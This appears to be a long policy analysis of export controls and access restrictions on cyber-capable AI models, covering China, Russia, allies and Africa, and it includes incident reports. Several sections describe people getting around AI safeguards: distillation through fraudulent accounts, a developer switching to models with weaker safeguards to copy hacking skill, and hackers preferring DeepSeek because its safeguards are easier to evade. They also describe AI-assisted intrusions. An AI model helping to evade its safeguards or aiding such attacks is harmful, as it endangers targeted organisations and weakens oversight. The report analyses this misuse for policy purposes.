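In its answers, the Commerce Ministry gave the risk of misuse as the official explanation. It said that malicious-code tools could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems, and that terrorists, criminals or other "non-state actors" might obtain them. This explanation fits the hacking ban and the developers' reductions. It fits the export catalogue as a whole less well, because a government afraid of hackers at home would regulate domestic use. China is also taking some domestic measures. In early November, an official at its main planning agency said that the country would build security measures into AI development, and the agency was speeding up new safety standards.

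Most of the other items are easier to explain as protection of valuable technology. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of industries in which other countries depend on China, such as rare earths, magnets and battery materials. The new draft lists AI alongside solar cells and gene therapies. In the Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors said China has a growing edge in these fields and called the revision "more than routine maintenance".

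Some Chinese-language commentary presents this as a point of pride. A column in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), described the listed technologies as the country's core assets and as leverage against American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. In the state-run Global Times report *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, analysts cited national security and preventing core technologies from leaving the country. None of this is official policy, and the ministry's answers do not mention bargaining, but the commentators' account matches the contents of the list better than the ministry's does.

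China's leaders may not see a conflict between the safety and competitive motives. ChinaTalk quotes Xi Jinping as saying in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security because it safeguards key technologies China has developed itself. Anthropic reasons similarly when it treats an American lead in AI as part of what protects the world.

Some evidence also suggests that China imitated other countries' controls. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, and California later used the same number in a state law. No released Chinese model has reached it, so Beijing probably borrowed the figure rather than deriving it from the risks of Chinese models. The ministry says that it drew on international practice and that all the major economies have introduced controls in these fields. The timing also has a precedent.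 In August 2020, China added AI technologies to the catalogue three weeks after President Trump banned transactions with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*.

However, that episode looks more like a countermeasure than a copy. Trump was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the 2020 additions covered the technology for personalised recommendations, which gave Beijing a say in any sale. The new rule on foreign control of Chinese technology works in the same way. Beijing also left Chinese companies free to sell access to hosted models abroad, including to customers who had just seen Washington switch off an American one. If it had simply been copying the June order, it would have restricted that access, because Lutnick had stopped foreigners from using hosted models.

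## Russia and the countries that depend on foreign models

China could respond to the American restrictions with its own because other countries want its models. Russia's state hackers are experienced, but the country has no leading AI developer. Most other countries don't have one either, so they depend on what American and Chinese companies will sell or give away.

### What Sber and Yandex have built

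Sber trains its own models and publishes the weights of many of them. *GigaChat Family* (2025) presented the first of these as designed for Russian from the start. In *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, Sber wrote that it had trained the next generation "without relying on foreign base weights". Sber still relies on foreign research. Its flagship, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, uses multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving method that China's DeepSeek invented and published.

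Yandex started its Alice AI language model from open-source weights and then trained it further on its own data, according to LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, an entry in an online directory. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said much the same in July 2026, remarking that Yandex had taken its "first pebble" from abroad. Neither account names the original developer, so the weights may or may not be Chinese.

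NSN's *Песков: Россия выпала из гонки лидеров в области ИИ* (2026) reported that Peskov also admitted the Sber and Yandex models "cannot compete" with the leading American ones. Sber's own figures support this. In *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the company compared its flagship with DeepSeek V3.2, an older model than the V4-Pro that AISI tested. Their averages over 15 tests were close, at 60.1 for GigaChat and 61.0 for DeepSeek. But on Terminal-Bench 2, which measures command-line work and is the closest of the 15 to hacking, GigaChat scored 13.5 and DeepSeek 29.2.

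No independent body appears to have published a test of a Russian model's hacking skill, and Sber's list doesn't include one. MERA, a Russian benchmark, has coding results for an earlier GigaChat model, but Sber's team submitted them. CNews's *В Сбербанке разработана универсальная агентная модель* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Sber announced GigaCode Agentic, a model with the skills of a programmer and a cybersecurity specialist. Until outsiders test it, nobody can say whether Russia has a cyber-capable model of its own.

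### How Russia reacted to Mythos

Anthropic had barred Russian firms before Mythos Preview existed. Mona Arkhipova, an independent security expert, told Kommersant (*Mythos развенчал банковскую защиту*) that she hoped only security experts and banks would get the model. But she thought Russian banks could not prevent the threat without it. She therefore accepted the safety argument for restricting Mythos and objected only to excluding Russian defenders.

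An expert at the Moscow security firm Kaspersky called the launch a new stage in the history of information security, according to 360.ru's *Банки всего мира под угрозой?* (2026). The article also wrongly described Mythos as based on Llama, Meta's open model. A specialist interviewed in Gazeta.ru's *«Выпустили джинна из бутылки»* (2026) credited much of the earlier fall in Russian bank thefts to a central-bank unit that passes warnings from one bank to all the others. Russian banks can keep using that defence without Mythos.

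Other coverage presented Mythos as a weapon aimed at Russia. In June, *Самую закрытую модель Anthropic дали разведке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the US National Security Agency was planning cyber operations with the model. In August, Antipov reported that the agency was secretly testing it on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian networks. These reports are not proof, but Russians who believe them have good reason to see the restriction as competitive strategy.

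The Kremlin has said little about Mythos itself. President Putin attended a closed meeting on cybersecurity on 14 October, and Vedomosti's *Песков: Путин примет участие в совещании по кибербезопасности* (2026) quoted Peskov as saying that some states were trying to use AI as a weapon. The newspaper also reported that the security firm Positive Technologies counted 1.7 million AI-assisted intrusion attempts from July to September, about five times as many as in the previous quarter. These attempts rose from 1.1% to 5.6% of all attacks. By those figures, the total was roughly 30 million in each quarter, so attackers may mostly have added AI to attacks they would have made anyway.

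Stanislav Kuznetsov, Sber's deputy chairman, was more specific at a conference in late November, covered in Lenta.ru's *На AI Journey рассказали о защите от киберугроз нового класса* (2026). He called Mythos a new cyberweapon and cited an expert estimate that the world had 6 to 18 months to prepare for it. He said that a break-in takes up to 30 hours, while approving and installing updates takes 20 days. In a poll of the audience, 21% said their organisations could repel a Mythos-class attack and 35% did not know.

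The Russian government also wants to rely less on foreign AI. Putin called for this in November 2025, months before Mythos Preview appeared, according to RTVI's *Песков раскрыл, как Кремль относится к нейросетям*. In March, Andrew Osborn of Reuters reported on draft rules that would let the government ban or restrict foreign models, including Claude, and would probably benefit Sber and Yandex. The rules are planned to take effect in 2027. Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in Russia.

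### Experienced hackers without a leading developer

The better a foreign open-weight model is than what a country already has, the more the country gains from it. An American agency with Mythos gains almost nothing from Kimi K3, and China has strong models of its own. Russia gains more than the United States or China. Its hackers can also make up for some of these models' weaknesses. GLM-5.3 is weak at long, multi-stage attacks, but an experienced team could use it for single exploits and plan the rest of the attack without it.

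Such models have been easy to get. In August, Alibaba published the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max, a few weeks after Moonshot announced the even larger Kimi K3 (*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*). Running models this large takes a lot of hardware, but Sber presumably has enough, since it trained a 702-billion-parameter model.

Sergei Lebed, the bank's head of cybersecurity, told the November conference that open models, above all Chinese ones, are as good as Western offensive systems of the same class. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 suggest he was exaggerating. He also said that in the past month his team had found more than ten flaws that defenders did not know about, but Lenta.ru did not report which model or products were involved. If he is right about the flaws, Russian defenders are benefiting from the models they can obtain. At the same conference, Sber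 presented MARS, a system that uses several attacking AI agents to find vulnerabilities and also protects against them, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил систему защиты от кибератак с использованием ИИ* (2026).

Russia has little to withhold in return, since few foreign organisations would be harmed by losing access to GigaChat. Its supply of new models depends partly on the Chinese government and on companies such as Alibaba. If Chinese developers stopped publishing new models, Russia would fall further behind, but its users could keep the ones they have already downloaded.

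Anthropic's ban has not stopped Russian intelligence from using Claude, if the company's attribution is correct. In September 2026, the company reported that a Russia-linked group had used the model at nearly every stage of operations against Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Пов'язана з РФ хакерська група використовувала Claude для кібератак проти України*. The group's methods resembled those of Midnight Blizzard, which the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service. A Russian bank would find it harder than a spy to hide its identity when opening an account, and it would be breaking the rules in its own name. The ban may therefore hinder Russian defenders more than Russian spies, as in Commey's first proposition.

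### Kaspersky

Western governments distrusted Russian security firms long before Mythos. In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security warned against Kaspersky's anti-virus products, and the company has since threatened to sue, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Kaspersky fights Western sanctions* (2026). The US Commerce Department later banned Kaspersky from providing cybersecurity services to Americans because the Russian government could influence the company, according to KKMP's *U.S. Sanctions and Export Control Measures against Kaspersky Lab*.

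The same reasoning supports keeping Mythos from Kaspersky. Even if its staff don't intend to misuse the model, the Russian state could compel them to hand over access or findings. But some countries choose Kaspersky for its expertise and threat information, and others because they distrust American firms, as Lawfare noted. Excluding Kaspersky leaves those customers somewhat less protected. Nobody has measured by how much, and Mosk had too little data on Russian firms to try.

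### Germany, the EU and the UK

Russia could expect to be denied access to Mythos, but Germany, an American ally, also lacked it. In May 2026, Claudia Plattner, president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, told a closed session of a parliamentary committee that neither EU nor national authorities had tested the model. Her agency had to rely on countries with access, such as the UK and the US. Politico reported her remarks, citing three legislators who were present, and Investor.bg relayed the report. Investor.bg also said that 30 members of the European Parliament had asked the European Commission for a plan against AI-assisted hacking. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its most advanced model the same month.

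Plattner was also worried about China, where several developers had stopped updating models that used to be open. She feared that they would not share their best models with trusted defenders as Anthropic had. The summer's releases from Moonshot and Alibaba suggested that she was wrong about Chinese developers moving away from open models, but Alibaba's decision to keep its latest weights private suggests that she may have been only a few months early.

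Britain had an advantage over Germany because AISI, a government institute, tested Mythos Preview in April. But that testing did not give British defenders access to the model, and in June British companies and hospitals lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. Security specialists quoted in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* concluded that a company should treat an AI model as an outside dependency, like its cloud provider, and plan for losing it.

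### Africa's double exclusion

*Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026), presented at a conference in Addis Ababa, argues that Africa cannot obtain the best models or easily run its own. No African government, operator or university was among the named recipients of Mythos, and Gorsky saw nothing an African government could do to change that. The alternative is to run an open-weight model, which requires equipment, electricity and trained people. Africa has 18% of the world's population but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity. In the latest national counts, from 2023, Nigeria had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals and the United States had 482,985.

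Some of this is less certain than Gorsky suggests. Most recipients were unnamed, so some may have been African. He also dates the Mythos programme to autumn 2025, about half a year too early. An African bank approved to use Mythos would not need its own accelerators or a stronger power grid, because a hosted model runs in someone else's data centre. It would still need skilled staff, so the shortage of training is harder to get around than the shortages of hardware and power.

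Gorsky makes a more original point about suppliers. Huawei built an estimated 70% of Africa's 4G networks, and Anthropic's rules bar Huawei from using Claude, so the company responsible for fixing much of the continent's telecoms equipment is excluded too.

He says Africa cannot build a frontier laboratory in time, because Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. He recommends sharing threat information with international bodies, adopting safety rules Europe has already written, and negotiating with the companies that have the models. Eight months after the launch of Mythos Preview, the first two recommendations still look sensible, and Anthropic's October application scheme has made the third easier.

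| Place | Spring 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Barred from Claude | Still barred, but free to download Chinese open weights |
| EU | No authority had tested Mythos by May | ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, reportedly had access by early June, before the US order; organisations can apply since October |
| UK | AISI tested Mythos Preview | AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2; organisations can apply since October |
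| Africa | No named recipient | Organisations can apply since October, if they meet the security requirements |

Permission to apply is not access, and for the top tier the decision still depends partly on Washington.

### Access that another government can revoke

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) make the fullest case for treating access to the best models as a matter of national defence. They argue that attackers increasingly use these models, so a country whose defenders lack them will fall behind. To show how quickly the models are improving, they cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier. Each attempt with the newer model cost about £65.

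The June order, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called unprecedented, showed that a foreign government can cut off access to such models without notice. It initially made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to a chokepoint, a position in a global network that lets one state cut off others. Attackers keep much of their capability even after a cutoff, because they can download open weights or abuse ordinary accounts. A country may therefore lose the best models for defence while attackers use nearly equivalent ones against it.

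The argument is weakest on how much defenders would lose today. Woodward and Rogoyski call the danger prospective, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They also accept that sorting alerts, prioritising patches and reviewing code often don't need the best model. They generalise from one order that lasted 18 days, although Washington's continuing influence over who gets new models makes another such order more likely.

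### Sovereign AI and the layered remedy

When access to AI can be cut off from abroad, the obvious response is sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country controls itself. Satellite navigation is a precedent. The United States could deny others the use of GPS in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make even its European allies pay for their own system, Galileo. In April, France's minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, was already calling for Europe to build its own AI-based cyber defence, Investor.bg reported.

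But a leading AI model may be harder to duplicate than a satellite system, because it goes out of date quickly. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect single runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while one leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Even the United Arab Emirates, which has reportedly invested about $148 billion since early 2024, still depends on American chips and had to accept export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

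Matching an older model is much cheaper, because the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend several layers of protection instead of a race to the front:

- **Guaranteed access.** Governments would negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exceptions for allies.
- **Domestic computing.** A country would run licensed or open-weight models for its government and critical infrastructure on machines it controls, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.
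- **Several suppliers.** Organisations would use at least two, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model stored locally as a fallback.
- **Testing and skills.** Tens of millions of dollars a year would pay for independent evaluation and for people who can run and adapt the models. Small countries could pool their resources.
- **Basic security.** Patching and better passwords would come before any spending on training a model.

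The last item is probably the best value, since it helps against attackers with any model. The advice on suppliers is more awkward because the producing countries are, in practice, America and China, so a European hospital that followed it strictly would send some of its work to a Chinese service. Running a Chinese model on European computers is safer, but a model as large as Kimi K3 needs expensive hardware. This fallback also depends on American politics. In July, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued publicly that defenders need open models as capable as the ones attackers use.

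Guaranteed access would address the June problem most directly, but a guarantee from Washington helps only if Washington is willing to keep it in an emergency. Countries would therefore do better to both negotiate for access and maintain a fallback than to do either alone.

### Does excluding friendly defenders fit the safety reading?

Safety is a reasonable argument for giving American companies access first. Every additional organisation with access is another place from which someone could steal or misuse the model, and American officials can inspect an American company more easily than a foreign one. Foreign defenders also benefit from the partners' patches without having the model.

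This is a better reason for keeping the initial list short than for making the BSI wait. A cyber agency needs to know what attackers may soon be able to do, and a supervised test on Anthropic's own computers would have created little risk of theft. Anthropic expanded the programme in June, eight weeks after the launch. The lag that AISI measured for Chinese models was two to four times as long.

Even so, Anthropic's conduct towards allies is fairly consistent with a safety motive. It let the British government test the model from the start, and it reportedly gave NATO and ENISA access before any American order forced it to reconsider. It may also have wanted them as customers, but a company pursuing only an American advantage would have had less reason to give them access.

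The US government's treatment of its allies is hard to explain as a safety measure. The users it approved for Mythos 5 in June were all American, although Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, is no more likely than an American bank to attack a power grid. Even if American users were easier to supervise, a government concerned mainly with preventing attacks would have given allied cyber agencies access early, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend.

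Anthropic can reasonably refuse to give Mythos to a mobile operator in Ethiopia if it cannot secure the model, and to Huawei because of China's reporting rules. Together, these refusals leave the operator's subscribers dependent on equipment that neither the operator nor Huawei can check with Mythos.

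## Incident reports: copying, leaks and attacks

Organisations that Anthropic or OpenAI refuse to serve can still train their own models on an American model's answers, use the model under a false name, or attack with a weaker model. Public reports of such cases come mostly from developers with products to protect, governments that want to keep a national lead, and security firms that sell defences. Most of the reports concern ordinary commercial models. Nobody has confirmed that a rival copied Mythos, and the June claim of China-linked access to it remains unproven.

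### The exchanges that Anthropic counted

Distillation requires many answers from the stronger model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. The numbers were far larger by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five. The last column gives each developer's daily average.

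| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, four fifths of them from Alibaba. The totals are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover different lengths of time. DeepSeek's daily average, for example, was more than three times Moonshot's. The totals also include exchanges used for work other than collecting answers. Z.ai used most of one batch of three million to clean up text it already had.

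Anthropic competes with these companies and has called for stronger export controls on China. It can reliably count requests on its own computers, but identifying the senders is harder because they went through resellers and used false identities. Some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, but outsiders cannot check them.

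Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic thinks one Moonshot user probably belonged to the Chinese military, and it says a DeepSeek user was working with data from a Russian defence agency. If Anthropic is right, people it would never have accepted as customers were unknowingly using Claude and sending secrets to an American company, including working passwords for a Russian government database.

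### Moonshot's denial and the evidence on Kimi K3

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made a more specific claim on 22 July, saying that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5. He gave no public evidence, according to Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers also objected to the lack of public evidence, and that some credited the model's technical innovations. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture.

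Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, repeated the claim in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused six Chinese firms of large-scale copying, probably with their government's knowledge. Their account of who copied what is mostly lists of models and skills, and some of the dates are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

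The dates also limit what Fable 5 could have contributed to Kimi K3. Anthropic sold Fable 5 for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable 5 for about 18 days before the announcement, which is enough time to refine a nearly finished model but not to build one. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's copying mentions Opus but not Fable.

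The best public evidence came from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Training on Claude's answers would explain this, but so would training on web pages that quote Claude. If Moonshot was forwarding customers' requests to Claude at the time, some of the answers may have been Claude's.

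OpenAI's claim is narrower. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the working a model does before it answers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI logged 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users but did not know whether one actor was behind them all. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot and said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded. The attempts peaked on 24 and 25 July, so the peak cannot explain results that Moonshot had announced the week before.

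Moonshot's denial is compatible with most of this, because the company may have collected Claude's answers on a large scale and still owe most of K3's improvement to its architecture. The practice also occurs outside China. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* pointed out that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

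### Whether hacking skill survives copying

Copying undermines a restriction on hacking only if the copy can hack, and Anthropic says it can. In its research, distilled models gained dangerous abilities even when the collected answers contained little about hacking or biology, because general reasoning helps with nearly everything. This is plausible for hacking, which relies heavily on programming and planning long tasks, two of the skills that copiers wanted most. But Anthropic gives no figures for the effect in its report, and it benefits from the conclusion because any protection of its product against copying then counts as a safety measure.

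There are also reasons to expect a copied model to lack the hardest skills. A copier can collect only what the original model produces in response to its requests. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek extracted some of Claude's hidden reasoning as well as its answers, but Fable 5 passes flagged hacking requests to a weaker model. Building a difficult exploit also takes many failed attempts on a running program, so a model probably has to practise as well as read someone else's solutions. If the US government is right, Kimi K3 learned from the same underlying model that Mythos 5 uses, yet it never built an exploit that ran arbitrary code in the British and American tests. In that case, either the filter prevented it from copying that skill or 18 days was too short to acquire it.

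Z.ai's case is the best evidence that a developer can copy hacking skill on purpose. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers tried to collect Fable's cyber skills before releasing GLM-5.3 and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. They turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's top model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos in Anthropic's test of building working attacks. This is consistent with successful copying, but nobody outside Z.ai knows how much the copied answers contributed. Z.ai made fewer than 2% of the exchanges in the table, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much hacking skill a rival gained.

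Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, so vetting customers seems to have worked better than filtering a public model. However, Z.ai may not have needed Mythos if another company's public model was good enough. If a developer protects its own model well, copiers may turn to a competitor's.

Anthropic cannot prevent the theft of a model's weights by vetting its customers, and a thief could use the model without the filters. The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies to China-linked groups in the year to March 2026. The figure covers the whole sector and is not evidence that anyone has stolen an AI model.

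### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

In late November, Reuters reported that protection against copying had begun to slow Chinese developers. The article, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One source partly attributed the delay to better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, so the safeguards may account for only a few weeks of delay. The source expected new American limits on computing to push the release into 2027.

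Moonshot also found it harder to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to another source, and began copying Google's and Meta's instead. If so, the safeguards slowed Moonshot but did not end the copying. But anonymous insiders may prefer to blame Washington or Anthropic for a late product, and Z.ai did release a model that month, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three to four times its size.

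Even a longer delay would help defenders only moderately. Under Commey's assumptions, if defenders need six months on average, raising the average wait for a substitute from 5.5 months to 8.5 would increase a six-month window's chance of success from 42% to 48%. Doubling the defenders' speed would increase it more.

### The rule on remote computing

Chinese developers cannot freely import Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them in other countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting this, which took effect three days later. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is roughly the power of 750 H100s, an Nvidia chip that has needed an export licence for China since 2022. VOA reported that operators already providing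 such services have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and that the department will consider requests case by case.

The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. Within days, it led Moonshot to scrap a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre and Nvidia to tell its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries, according to reports relayed by Reuters.

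Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model about every six months since July 2025. One source told Reuters that the company expects the gap between releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, which would put the release of its next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027. Moonshot is already looking for capacity in Europe.

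Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher, told VOA that protection against copying mainly slows updates to existing models, because developers use copied answers in the later stages of training, while limits on computing slow the huge initial training runs behind new flagships. Chan expects the American lead to widen in the near term. He also thinks that moving to Chinese chips could make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. In that case, the rule would extend the American lead now but might shorten it later.

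### Is slowing a rival's whole AI programme a safety measure?

Both measures have a respectable safety argument. A model's hacking skill comes from its general skill at programming and reasoning, so nobody has found a way to slow a rival's progress in hacking alone. Casual attackers depend on models they can download, and Chinese developers publish most of the best ones. Delaying GLM-5.5 by three months would make those attackers wait three months longer for it, whatever the US government's motive.

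American officials mostly gave a different reason, which was to protect the American lead in AI. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) described the computing rule as a step to limit China's ability to train its best models with American chips. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI warned of a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, worried that copying could close the gap with American companies, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Anthropic gave both reasons in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, objecting that copiers get powerful abilities cheaply and that the copies lack safeguards.

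The terms of the computing rule also fit competition better than cyber safety. Whether it applies depends on where a company has its headquarters and how much computing it rents, so it treats a Chinese firm training a medical model like one training a hacking model. It also does nothing about models that already exist. A hacking group could probably rent enough chips to run Kimi K3 without reaching the threshold. A rule designed around hacking might offer licences to developers that remove offensive functions or let outsiders test their models before release. The department could still do this, since it decides case by case.

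The rule is therefore best described as a competitive measure that may also improve safety. The safety case for safeguards against copying is stronger, at least where they protect hacking skills. Z.ai's attempt to copy Fable targeted the abilities that Anthropic restricts.

### Attacks through hosted models

Copying a model takes months, but an attacker can also use an American model directly. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude even though Anthropic did not allow access from China. Because the model ran on infrastructure that Anthropic could monitor, the company noticed the attack and ended it. Anthropic then expanded its detection systems and published the case to help other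 defenders.

The attribution may be weaker than it first sounded. This September, Anthropic described the campaign in its November case as "suspected" state-sponsored. Anthropic also has an interest in how people read the story, because catching spies makes a developer look powerful and responsible.

Monitoring does not always work quickly. In one criminal case from Anthropic's September report, an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack more organisations. In another, a group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. Anthropic eventually shut these operations down, but the victims had already lost their data. All the cyberattacks in the report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which is some evidence that their stricter safeguards work, although the company can report only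 what it notices.

### Attacks with DeepSeek

On 29 October 2026, CrowdStrike reported that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had begun a campaign on 17 October, mainly using the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The group connected the model to ARTEX, a freely available attack program, and a person directed the work in Mandarin. CrowdStrike counted targets in at least 14 countries in 11 days, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). There were more than 200 targets, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American semiconductor firms.

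The number of successful attacks is less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed what the intruders did after breaking in at nine organisations. It told CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, but The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains that this count includes cases in which the firm had only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that the attackers could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 by hand. CrowdStrike sells software that detects such attacks and recommended it in the report. It is also a Glasswing partner, so it gains if the public thinks defenders need the best models.

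Restricting Mythos would not have prevented this campaign. DeepSeek's models are worse than the American ones at attacking a whole network, but a human operator can make up for some of the difference. The attackers seem to have gained mainly speed and the ability to pursue more targets at once, and a cheap model may be good enough for that.

These accounts don't specify whether Vapor Panda downloaded DeepSeek or used it through a hosted service. If it used a hosted service, the provider could have closed the account, but the group could then have continued with a downloaded copy. Withdrawing the attack program had also achieved little. Its author took down the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies are still circulating.

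### The cases that nobody reports

Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor their own services, but nobody can monitor every private computer running a Chinese model. Abuse of American models is therefore more likely to come to light, and a simple count of incidents would overstate the danger of hosted models relative to open ones. The hosting companies also miss some abuse. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said that hackers had used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

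Investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used. TeamT5 could say only that one group had probably used DeepSeek, and CrowdStrike never identified the second model in the Vapor Panda campaign. It is also unclear how fast attacks are increasing. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over, but part of that rise may come from investigators learning what to look for.

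The main benefit of a restriction is the hardest to see, because an attacker who gives up on a model leaves no incident to report. TeamT5's research provides rare evidence of how attackers choose models. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, said that Chinese hackers want Western models but prefer DeepSeek because its safeguards are much easier to get around. The researchers had not yet seen an attack with the stronger Kimi K3, which they think costs too much to run. Even so, the state-linked groups that TeamT5 follows more than doubled their attacks after they started using AI.

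## Historical comparisons: encryption, hacking tools and GPT-2

The main restrictions on cyber-capable models are less than a year old, so it is too early to say how they will turn out. The closest precedents are older software restrictions, which have had longer to succeed or fail: American export controls on encryption, an international control on hacking tools, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept secret until someone stole it, and OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold the language model GPT-2.

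### Encryption export controls

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A spy without the key can try every possible one, and each additional bit in the key doubles the number of possibilities. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many. In 1994, the US government classed encryption products as munitions and usually refused permission to export those with keys longer than 40 bits, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history that sides with the opponents of the controls. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus therefore made weaker versions of their products for foreign customers. Many companies could not afford to make two versions, so some Americans got the weak one too.

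Officials feared that strong encryption abroad would make it harder to spy on foreign targets. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, said in 1997 that the government had set the export limit at what the NSA could crack. Licensing also let officials watch and influence the encryption that companies sold at home. The government sought an advantage for its spies, and American companies paid for it. In 1998, the Economic Strategy Institute projected that the controls would cost $35 billion to $95 billion over five years.

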